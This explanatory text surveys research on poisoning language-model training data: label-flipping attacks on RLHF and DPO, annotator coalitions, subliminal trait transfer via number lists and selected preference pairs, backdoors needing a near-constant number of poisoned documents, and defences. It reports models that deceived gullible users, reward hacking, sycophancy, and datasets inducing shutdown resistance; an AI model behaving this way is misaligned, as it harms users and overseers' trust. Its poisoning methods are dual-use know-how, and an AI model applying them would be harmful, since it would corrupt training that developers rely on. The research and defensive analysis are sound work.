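Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use this fact to analyse DPO for log-linear models. In such a model, each answer has a fixed list of numerical features, $\psi$, and training only adjusts how much weight each feature gets. Flipping a label changes the gradient, which tells training which way to adjust the weights, by

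$$\Delta g = \beta\,(\psi^{+} - \psi^{-}),$$

where $\psi^{+}$ and $\psi^{-}$ are the features of the originally preferred and rejected answers. The change is the same at every point in training, so the effects of many flips simply add up. Careless mistakes involve all sorts of features and largely cancel out. The 1,500 extra votes in the running example all favour the same attribute, so their common part accumulates.

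If a neural network's features change during training, so does the effect of flipping a label. Yang and colleagues show that this effect is fixed in the reward-model stage of RLHF if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features.

### The least an attacker must pay

Because flips add up, it is possible to calculate how many an attacker would need at a minimum. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular set of weights. At that point the honest data would still pull the model away, with a gradient $g^\dagger$, and the flips have to cancel this pull. Yang and colleagues limit each answer's features to length 1, so one flip can contribute at most $2\beta$. If the attacker will accept a remaining pull of size $t$, the number of flips $K$ must satisfy

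$$K \ge \frac{\|g^\dagger\| - t}{2\beta}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ seems to make the attack harder here, but it made a coalition more powerful in the running example. These results are compatible because $g^\dagger$ also depends on $\beta$.

A further result covers how similar the comparisons are. No attack with $K$ flips can succeed if

$$(\|g^\dagger\| - t)^2 > B^2\left(K + \mu K(K-1)\right),$$

where $B$ is the largest effect of any single flip and $\mu$, between 0 and 1, is the greatest overlap in direction between any two. If the directions don't overlap at all, 100 flips can push at most ten times as hard as the strongest one. If they overlap completely, 100 flips can push up to 100 times as hard. Varied comparisons are therefore harder to turn towards a single goal. In practice this guarantee is fragile, because two nearly identical comparisons anywhere in the dataset bring $\mu$ close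 to 1, and the condition then adds almost nothing to the simple count. Yang and colleagues' tests on real preference data were also small, with at most 401 comparisons.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, ask how cheaply an annotator could give a reward model a chosen set of scores by changing votes alone. Their reward model has $n$ features and learns from $N$ comparisons. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, many different patterns of votes produce exactly the same reward model, so the attacker needs only the cheapest of them. Let $d$ list the changes in vote shares that a straightforward attack would make, and let $Pd$ be the part of $d$ that affects the reward model. If cost means the total change in vote shares, the minimum lies between

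$$\frac{\|Pd\|_2^2}{\|Pd\|_\infty} \quad\text{and}\quad \|d\|_1.$$

The upper limit is what the straightforward attack requires. The lower limit can be far below it when most of $d$ has no effect on the reward model. In simulations, attacks could require less than the straightforward one once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. The running example's 100,000 comparisons would be about 24 times the 4,096 features of Llama-2-7b, one of the models in the study, which would leave plenty of room for a smaller attack.

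The reductions in label flips on real datasets were smaller than that might suggest. Kusaka and colleagues started with an attack that flipped 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. They could drop 8% to 13% of the flips on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 20% to 30% on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000. On a dataset of 3,820 they could drop none. On HH-RLHF, the attack with fewer flips also worked less well, and for one of the three models it lengthened answers only half as much as the original attack.

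These minimum numbers of label changes assume an attacker who can see the whole dataset and change any label in it. Coalition members see only the pairs the platform gives them, so they would probably need more votes. A defender can therefore use the minimum as a cautious planning estimate, but only while the reward model's features stay fixed. If training also changes the features, Kusaka and colleagues show that the worst-case attack can require far fewer label changes.

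### Votes on topics that nobody else covers

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a user could change in a chatbot with only prompts and votes. They mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes instead of preference pairs. The standard set-up used 2,000 items, 10% from a simulated attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback.

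The votes changed the model's factual claims as well as its style. On two-option questions about invented things, the model picked the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% of the time afterward, depending on the type of prompt the attacker had used. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to about 81%. The model also used an insecure piece of code in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning barely changed, so the test would not have revealed the attack.

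False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. In runs with up to 5,000 items, the model still gave its original answers when it had no options to choose from. False claims appeared only in a preliminary run with 10,000 items, half of them from the attacker, and in just 16% of answers. DPO also gave weaker results, about 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers, though Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable.

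The attacker could only do what real users can do, which is write prompts and vote. The set-up was less realistic in other ways, because commercial models are much larger, their developers may filter feedback, and a single user would struggle to supply a tenth of that feedback. A coalition could more easily supply a few hundred votes on one narrow subject, and adding thousands of ordinary items did little to weaken the effect of such votes.

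Hillel and colleagues suspect that ordinary feedback pushes the model in unrelated directions. This fits the arithmetic of flipped labels, because a vote about a recipe does not cancel a vote about an invented animal. The attacker supplied 10% of the dataset, but the relevant share is that of votes on the subject of the attack, which was close to 100%. In the running example, by contrast, honest contributors supply 95% of the votes on the disputed attribute. A developer who checks only a coalition's share of the whole dataset could badly underestimate its influence on an obscure topic.

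### Small groups that a model can recognise

A few votes can also have a large effect if the model can identify who is likely to cast them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with prior safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Some of these users were "gameable", meaning they approved of harmful answers that pleased them. After each round, the researchers trained the next version of the model with KTO on the best- and worst-rated conversations.

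Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds when all users were gameable. In simulated therapy conversations, the model encouraged drug use and violence. When a booking system failed, it told users their reservation had gone through, because they could not see the error and rated good news higher. It also talked people into risky choices, such as skipping medication, and agreed with extreme political views.

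Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% gameable users. The model learned to behave badly with those users and normally with the other 98%. It could tell them apart because each conversation came with notes on the user's history and character, which described some users as gullible and others as independent. If the model had behaved the same way with everyone, ratings from the 98% would have far outweighed the rest. With the notes, it could earn high ratings from both groups. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of person, although nobody inserted it deliberately.

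Mixing in standard safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another language model before training often helped, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying about reservations to nudging people not to make them. Common tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and they showed no difference when 2% of users were gameable.

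The users were language models following instructions, and the notes made some of them unusually easy to identify. In follow-up experiments with subtler clues, the model was sometimes slightly worse at telling users apart. Paid annotation mostly avoids this weakness because the model usually has no information about the person who will grade it. The risk is greatest for chatbots that remember their users and learn from those users' ratings. In principle, a coalition could use the same mechanism to affect only one kind of user, though Williams and colleagues did not test this.

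### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pooled votes helped change a deployed model without any attacker when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in 2025. The update finished rolling out on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI adjusted the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

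According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. Some expert testers felt the new version was slightly off, but OpenAI released it, partly because users in a small trial liked it. That trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included the same kind of votes that had helped cause it.

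OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the votes contributed. Still, by OpenAI's account, normal testing missed a mild, sincere preference for agreeable answers spread across a huge number of people, and a coalition's tilt could look much the same.

Shapira and colleagues explain how such a preference gets into a reward model. When a user states a false belief, the model can learn whether to favour agreement or correction only from "mixed pairs", which compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects the user. What it learns depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer is preferred, not on the number of pairs in which it is usually preferred. A few pairs in which the correction is strongly preferred can therefore outweigh many in which agreement is slightly preferred.

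Shapira and colleagues tested this with prompts that contained a user's mistake, giving public reward models 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt. On 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When they generated more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest. They also suspect that the bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as ChatGPT users do, but they have not tested this.

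### Harm ratings and missing topics

When raters in a red-teaming pool judge harm, the honest ones mostly agree about the worst cases. Suppose 95% of them prefer a refusal to detailed instructions for building a weapon. If the coalition from the running example prefers the instructions 80% of the time, the pooled rate falls only to 91%, and the reward model still scores the refusal much higher. The coalition would have far more effect on borderline material, such as blunt medical advice or cruel satire, where honest raters might split evenly. Biased ratings would therefore be more likely to change how the model responds to borderline requests than to make it help with obvious crimes.

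A developer would have trouble recognising the bias, because honest crowds already differ in how they treat harm. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that votes from a general chatbot arena did not really favour less harmful answers, unlike the other preference datasets it examined. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes users who deliberately rewarded harm, praising a model to encourage it while they tried to get around its safety training. These users may have had no connection with each other, but their approval pushes in the same direction.

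A coalition could also do damage by avoiding a topic. If nobody in the pool produces a mixed pair on that topic, with one harmful answer and one safe one, the reward model can only generalize from other topics. Every label in the dataset could be honest, so checks for false votes would find nothing wrong. A 5% coalition that avoided a topic everyone covers would withhold only about 5% of the data on it, but a coalition that included 12 of the 20 red-teamers qualified for a specialist topic would withhold more than half.

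Preference datasets normally cover topics unevenly, even without a coalition. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compared the examples that contain claims in three preference datasets. Those in HH-RLHF were mostly about facts and knowledge, while Community Alignment had relatively more about morality, relationships and how people see themselves. A missing topic is therefore poor evidence of an attack. Whatever the cause, a developer can close the gap by counting the mixed pairs on each topic before training and paying for more where there are few.

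## How harmless examples combine during fine-tuning

A developer who knew which attribute a coalition favoured could count the surplus votes for it, but counting doesn't help when the training items have no visible connection to the behaviour they cause. Since 2025, researchers have built such datasets from lists of numbers, ordinary preference pairs and harmless facts.

### A trait that passes through lists of numbers

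In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed one copy of a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers. After discarding any reply that contained more than numbers, they fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on the rest. The student never saw the instruction, but it became significantly more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Fine-tuning a student on the teacher's code or written-out reasoning can pass on a trait in the same way.

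*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) offers an explanation for how a student model can pick up a teacher model's preference from digits the teacher generated. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers modify in turn. Adding one fixed list, called a steering vector, to the activations can change the model's tone or preferences. Instructing the teacher to love owls has mostly the same effect as adding such a vector. It makes the teacher more likely to talk about owls and also slightly changes which digits it picks. A student that learns to imitate those digits acquires a similar vector, which then affects what it says about animals.

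When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the number lists, the student picked up almost none of the trait. Undoing the student's shift in that direction removed more than half of the behaviour. The vectors also helped predict which traits would pass to the student. For example, steering could not make one of the models favour raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and training on number lists did not pass on those preferences either.

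The effect usually requires a teacher and student that started as the same model. The digits that a vector favours depend partly on quirks of that model, so learning the same vector does little to help a model with different internals. However, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found weak transfer between different models.

They also found that the effect depends heavily on the training method. They fine-tuned students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that had been told to love cats. When training could adjust all of a student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. With the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that uses less compute and restricts each change to a few directions, the figure was 87%. Feng and colleagues suspect that restricted training favours simple changes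 that fit many examples at once, and that a general fondness for cats is one of them. Adding new lists also strengthened the effect, but repeating a small set did not work as well.

Contributors who only vote on answers may still be able to pass a hidden preference to a model. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a student model with no special instruction wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge, another copy of the same model, measured how much more likely each list became under an instruction to love a certain animal. The list that gained most was labeled the preferred answer and the one that gained least the rejected answer. Training on these pairs made the student favor the animal more than a control model did, and swapping the labels made it favor the animal less. The effect was clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas.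 A human voter could not copy this judge unaided, because the differences between the lists can't be seen without the model's exact probabilities.

### Real preference pairs, chosen with a bias

People rarely vote on lists of numbers, but *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary preference data can have the same kind of effect. Its method, logit-linear selection, only chooses which existing pairs to train on, without changing the answers or which answer was preferred.

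The method starts with an instruction $s$ that would give a model the desired trait, such as an instruction to always reply in Spanish. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it computes a weight:

$$w = \left[\log \pi(y^+|x,s) - \log \pi(y^-|x,s)\right] - \left[\log \pi(y^+|x) - \log \pi(y^-|x)\right].$$

The first bracket is the margin by which the scoring model $\pi$ favours the preferred answer when given the instruction, and the second is the margin without it. A positive weight means the instruction increases the margin.

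Suppose the two answers have log-probabilities of −40 and −42 without the instruction, a margin of 2. With the instruction they fall to −41 and −43.5, a margin of 2.5, so $w = 0.5$. The instruction made both answers less likely, and the pair scores well only because the rejected answer's log-probability fell further. Neither answer needs to contain a word of Spanish. After adjusting for length, the method keeps the pairs with the highest weights and uses DPO to train a student on them without the instruction.

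Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain why this works. The log-probability of an answer is approximately the dot product of two vectors with about 10,000 dimensions each, one that depends on the instruction and one that depends on the prompt and answer. An instruction therefore corresponds to a direction, and almost every preference pair points slightly towards or away from it. Fine-tuning moves the model in the direction of the pairs' sum.

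If each pair moves the model 0.02 units towards or away from the trait, the movements in a random set of 25,000 pairs mostly cancel, leaving a net shift of around $0.02 \times \sqrt{25{,}000} \approx 3$ units in one direction or the other. If all 25,000 pairs point towards the trait, the shift is 500 units, even though each pair would look unremarkable to someone who read it alone.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts tested the method on Tulu 2.5, a public collection of preference data, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). They scored 740,000 pairs with a small model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, and kept 25,000 of them, about 3.4%. They made one selection using an instruction to always agree with the user, and another using an instruction to be an evil AI that wants people to suffer. They then trained the scoring model and four unrelated models on each selection. Three of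 the unrelated models have 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all five models, the intended trait became stronger than in the original model and in a model trained on randomly chosen pairs.

Unlike most experiments with number lists, this method transfers between unrelated models. According to Syla and Li, different models seem to represent prompts and answers in similar ways, so a pair that points towards a trait in one model tends to do so in others. An attacker would therefore not need a copy of the model the developer is training.

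The method also uses no false labels, so a developer could agree with every verdict in the dataset and still train a model with the hidden trait. Aden-Ali and colleagues removed examples directly related to the target behaviour before training, and they still made models answer in languages that did not appear in the selected data.

Results may be weaker in practice. Hu and colleagues cut every answer to its first 20 tokens (short pieces of text) for both scoring and training, whereas developers normally train on whole answers. Feng and colleagues tried the method on natural and synthetic preference data, including the SHP dataset. When the trait transferred at all, it transferred more strongly with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. It did not transfer when DPO's $\beta$ was small.

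That last result can be consistent with the formula for two answers, in which a small $\beta$ amplifies whatever the crowd prefers. The formula describes behaviour that people voted on, while a hidden trait has to spread to prompts unrelated to the votes. A small $\beta$ gives the model more freedom to change, so it may be able to fit each pair separately without any general shift.

The method may also work less well with example answers than with preference pairs, because Aden-Ali and colleagues find example answers less diverse. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) applied a version that uses example answers to eight behaviours, and it produced a usable dataset for only four.

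### Harmless facts that suggest a persona

A group would find it easier to coordinate examples its members can understand. In another 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to name birds, using 208 outdated names from an 1838 book. The model then behaved as if it lived in the nineteenth century, even on questions unrelated to birds. Each training answer was a real bird's name, and only the whole set suggested a period. The effect was much weaker in models with public weights.

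In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues describe fine-tuning a model on a small number of harmless facts about a historical figure. No single fact identifies the figure, but the model can adopt that person's outlook on ethics and everyday life.

In their own experiment, they placed facts about Adolf Hitler in the prompt of Llama 3.3 70B, without fine-tuning it, and asked it unrelated questions. After about six facts, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. Its alignment score, a measure of how acceptable its answers were, fell from about 92 to about 53.

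Berczi and colleagues found that the change followed an S-shaped curve, with little effect at first, then a rapid switch. A simple calculation gives the same shape. Suppose the odds of the persona start at 1 to 729 and each fact triples them. The probability is under 4% after three facts, 50% after six, and 96% after nine. Nine contributors could each supply one fact, and removing any one contributor would lower the probability only to about 90%. Fine-tuning may not follow this calculation, and a real corpus would contain many other facts that point away from the persona.

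Datasets with unexpected effects may be fairly common. Ye and colleagues used automated searches to find 6,575 of them, most with about 150 prompts and answers. The target behaviours included resisting shutdown and threatening the user. One dataset consisted of everyday questions, yet a model trained on it responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the datasets did only slightly better than chance at predicting their effects. The searches used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models they tried, the largest of which had 14 billion.

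But the effects were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained on the same data. The searches also relied on many trial training runs, which outside contributors cannot perform on the target model.

This can also happen by accident in commercial training. Ye and colleagues cite a case Anthropic reported in 2026, in which a dataset meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Anthropic discovered the cause only after releasing the model.

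### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing in honest data sometimes strengthens these effects instead of diluting them. They named the effect after homeopathy, whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a teacher model instructed to reply only in German wrote 5,000 number lists for prompts that all contained the name Michael. None of the lists contained any German, and a student model trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written without the German instruction, for prompts with other names or no name. A student trained on the combined lists answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

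The extra training did not cause the German answers. Training on the 5,000 German-influenced lists for the same number of steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many of those lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the mixture, German answers peaked at 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell to zero when the lists were all clean or all poisoned.

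The same thing happened with the old bird names, which don't require a teacher model. After training on 600 prompts that contained the name Michael and were answered with archaic bird names, Qwen3-8B showed a nineteenth-century persona in 8% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples that paired other names with current bird names raised this to 72%. The language model that judged these answers was lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

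Clarke and colleagues also tested a harmful trait, using examples of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal wording of a grading rule without doing the task properly. The tasks were trivial, and each came with a standing instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Developers sometimes add such instructions hoping that the model will cheat only when told to.

After training on 970 of these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under the same instruction, up from 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced about 80% of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary instruction. Misalignment under the grading-script instruction rose to 15.7%, even with fewer bad examples. It stayed at 4.5% under the ordinary instruction, so a test that used only that instruction would have missed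 the change.

### Why contrast helps

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits a formula to data while penalising large coefficients. In the German experiment, a poisoned example has two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. Let $u$ be the share of the German trait that the student links to the task, and $v$ the share it links to the name. To fit the poisoned examples, $u + v$ must be close to 1. The clean examples contain the task but not the trait, so fitting them requires $u$ to be close to 0.

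With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples, training minimises

$$n_p(1-u-v)^2 + n_c u^2 + a u^2 + c v^2.$$

The last two terms are the penalty, which keeps the student close to the original model. The task shapes the whole prompt and answer, while the name is a single word. Linking the trait to the task therefore takes a smaller adjustment, which makes $a$ much smaller than $c$. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

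$$v = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c)}.$$

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. For 5,000 poisoned examples, those values give the following results:

| Clean examples | Link to the task ($u$) | Link to the name ($v$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the student links nearly all of the trait, writing in German, to the task of continuing lists. Nobody notices, because a list of numbers can't be in German and an ordinary question doesn't involve a list. From clean examples, the student learns that the task alone does not produce the trait, so the name becomes the better explanation. The name can appear in any conversation, and the German appears with it.

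The clean examples have to resemble the poisoned ones. In the full version of the formula, $n_c$ is multiplied by a number $q$ between 0 (unrelated tasks) and 1 (the same task). At $q = 0$, $v$ stays at 0.03 however much clean data the developer adds. The experimental results mostly fit this formula. Replacing all the clean number lists with Alpaca, the general instruction corpus, reduced the German answers to zero. In the reward-hacking experiment, however, Alpaca still raised misalignment to 9.7%, while a set of mathematics problems had no such effect.

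The formula also implies a minimum amount of poison. With unlimited clean data, $v$ can't exceed $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is 0.25 for 500 poisoned examples and 0.03 for 50. In practice, Qwen3-8B began to answer in German with about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, did so only with a few thousand in a set of 30,000.

Other results fit the formula less well. If the clean task matches exactly, the formula predicts that the best mixture of 30,000 examples is about half poison, not the observed 30%, although the peak moved when Clarke and colleagues repeated the experiment. The formula also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German trait from about 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

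The poisoned prompts must also share a feature that the clean ones lack. When the researchers deleted the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine versions tested, including some in which more than 90% of answers had been in German. Training choices also matter. In most runs that adjusted all of Gemma's weights, the German answers appeared and then disappeared as training continued. The models tested had only 4 or 8 billion parameters, and nobody has shown the effect in a model the size of a commercial chatbot.

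### What separate contributors would need

In all these fine-tuning experiments, one party assembled the data. Hu and colleagues could search 740,000 pairs and discard 715,000. Clarke and colleagues wrote or chose both the poison and the clean examples. Contributors to a shared pool control only what they submit, so they could produce the same effects only if several further conditions held.

They would need a common rule for choosing what to submit. For logit-linear selection, they would have to run every pair through a language model, since people can't tell a pair's weight by reading it. They would also need to be free to skip comparisons, which a paid rater who must judge whatever appears on the dashboard can't do. Members without that freedom could still vote against their own judgement whenever the weight required it, but some of those votes would be false, and the method would lose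 its main advantage. Members could much more easily agree to submit old bird names or facts about one person.

If many contractors secretly use the same chatbot to write example answers, the model trained on those answers could pick up the chatbot's traits without anyone intending it. This is most plausible if both models were built from the same original model. None of these studies tested this in a real workforce.

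For the attack to work, the rest of the pool must not undo its effect. In the simple sum of 0.02-unit movements, honest preference pairs mostly cancel each other out, which suggests that a coalition's pairs would keep their influence however many honest pairs surround them. Experiments with number lists give reason to doubt this. Clarke and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Simon Schrodi and colleagues in which subliminal learning almost disappeared once a quarter of the lists came from a teacher without the trait. Hu and colleagues also found that students changed less as the share of unbiased lists grew.

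The clean lists in such mixtures push against the trait, because what a model writes without an instruction is, on average, slightly less likely when the model is given that instruction. Honest preference pairs may or may not do the same. Hu and colleagues trained on their 25,000 pairs alone, so their result doesn't show how those pairs would perform among the other 715,000.

Homeopathic learning is the exception, because honest contributors would supply the clean examples that the coalition needs. The coalition's members would have to put the same unusual feature in their prompts, and the developer would have to leave it in. This rules out contributors who only vote on other people's prompts, but not those who write instruction data or take part in red-teaming. To pass traits through number lists, the coalition would also need a teacher that started as the same model as the developer's.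 The bird names and reward-hacking examples don't require such a teacher.

Training a small model on a suspicious batch on its own can miss poisoned data. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the poison did little or nothing until they mixed it with clean data of the same kind. A more informative test would train a model on the mixture and compare it with one trained without the batch. The shared feature could also be accidental, such as a template or tag that one data supplier leaves on every item. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such marks before combining data from different sources, but they have not tested whether that prevents the effect.

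## How many contributions it takes

The number of contributions a coalition needs depends on what it is trying to do. Some manipulations need a certain fraction of the training data, so if a developer doubles the amount of honest data, the coalition must double its contributions too. Others need only a certain number of examples, so adding honest data gives little protection.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

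The best evidence for a fixed number comes from pre-training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

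Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random gibberish. A model that had learned the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is improbable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller, yet the backdoor was no weaker.

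Larger models also learn more from each example, which may have offset the extra clean text. To separate the effects of model size and clean text, Souly and colleagues continued training a single model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The backdoor in this test made the model switch from English to German. Its success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

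### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Outside contributors are more likely to reach the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the language-switching backdoor through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The backdoor worked more than 80% of the time once the data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

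The equations they fitted to these results imply that the number of poisoned examples needed grows roughly as $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 would raise that number by only about three to five. Other equations would fit nearly as well, so the exact formula matters less than how slowly the number grows.

The developer's training settings had a larger effect. The learning rate controls how far each example moves the model. In a set of 1,000 examples, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

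However, nearly all the extra clean data was unrelated to the backdoor. In the Llama experiment, the honest responses to harmful requests were refusals, and there were always exactly as many of them as poisoned examples. The experiment shows that ordinary questions and answers don't dilute a backdoor, but it didn't test the effect of adding many more refusals.

Another test by Souly and colleagues suggests that it takes far fewer examples to weaken a backdoor when the data is relevant to it. They further trained two GPT-3.5 models that had the language-switching backdoor on German questions answered in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate below 30%. In the Llama experiment, when all the poison came first, unrelated data eventually removed the backdoor too, but only after about 100,000 examples. The comparison is rough because the models and backdoors were different.

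The tests covered only simple behaviours: producing gibberish, changing language, or complying instead of refusing. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They also did not show that a backdoor from pre-training would survive a commercial developer's later training, and the backdoor almost disappeared in their small test of this.

### Effects that grow with the share

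Fu and colleagues describe their results in terms of share instead. They poisoned between 0.01% and 5% of HH-RLHF to make models mention a chosen company or politician after a trigger, and found what they call a log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8B and the company Tesla, it was

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is how often the model mentions Tesla and $r$ is the poisoned share of the data. By this equation, the model mentions Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a share of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%.

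Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The equation doesn't support that for very small shares, since poisoning the first 0.1% of the data raises a tiny frequency by only about 15%. The relationship also can't hold at every share, because for mentions of Donald Trump by the same model, the fitted line gives a frequency above 100% once the poisoned share passes about 2.7%.

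Fu and colleagues used a single dataset, so the share and the number of poisoned pairs rose together, by about 1,600 pairs for each percentage point. We can't tell from their results whether the share or the number mattered, so they don't contradict those of Souly and colleagues.

The number of contributions needed varies between backdoors. Nearly 5,000 poisoned pairs raised the rate at which Llama-3-8B mentioned Tesla by less than 6 percentage points when the trigger was an ordinary question, but by 97 points when it was a word that looked out of place. A model seems to learn a trigger more easily if it stands out from the surrounding text, though such a trigger should also be easier for a reviewer to spot.

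### When honest data pushes back

The difference between a count and a fraction comes down to how much honest data deals with the same question. Suppose honest contributors cast $M$ votes on whether an answer should have some attribute, and a share $p$ of those votes favour it. A coalition adds $K$ votes, all in favour. The majority then favours the attribute if $K + pM$ is more than half of $K + M$, which means

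$$K > (1 - 2p)\,M.$$

If 45% of honest votes favour the attribute, the coalition needs more than a tenth as many votes as the honest contributors cast: more than 100 against 1,000 honest votes, or more than 10,000 against 100,000. If only 30% favour it, the coalition needs more than four-tenths as many. In both cases, the number it needs grows in proportion to the number of honest votes.

If honest votes split evenly, any surplus creates a majority, but the resulting reward difference still shrinks as honest votes are added.

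When a trigger is rare, $M$ is close to zero because honest contributors never use the trigger. The coalition has nobody to outvote and only needs enough examples for the model to learn the connection. Souly and colleagues seem to have measured this minimum. An obscure topic can work the same way, which helps explain why a few hundred votes about invented animals could change a model's answers.

In 2023 Moritz Hardt, Eric Mazumdar, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Tijana Zrnic published a more general result in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*. They studied groups, such as gig workers, whose members coordinate changes to their own data to influence a platform's classifier. Each member adds a common signal to their items and gives those items the label the group wants. The group succeeds to the extent that the classifier later assigns this label to other items with the signal.

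Let $\varepsilon$ be the group's share of the data and $\xi$ the fraction of honest items that already contain the signal. Let $\Delta$ be the largest margin by which honest data favours some other label when the signal is present. If the classifier fits its training data perfectly, the group's success rate $S$ satisfies

$$S \ge 1 - \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\Delta\,\xi.$$

A small group can succeed if its signal is rare in honest data, or if honest data only weakly favours another label. Suppose one honest item in 100,000 contains the signal and $\Delta$ has its maximum value of 1. A group that supplies 0.1% of the data is then guaranteed to succeed at least 99% of the time.

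If the group has no special signal and wants to change the label of ordinary items, then $\xi = 1$. When honest data is split 70% to 30% in favour of another label, $\Delta = 0.4$, and the bound guarantees the group no success until it supplies about 29% of the data. The voting formula gives the same threshold, because $0.4M$ coalition votes are about 29% of the total.

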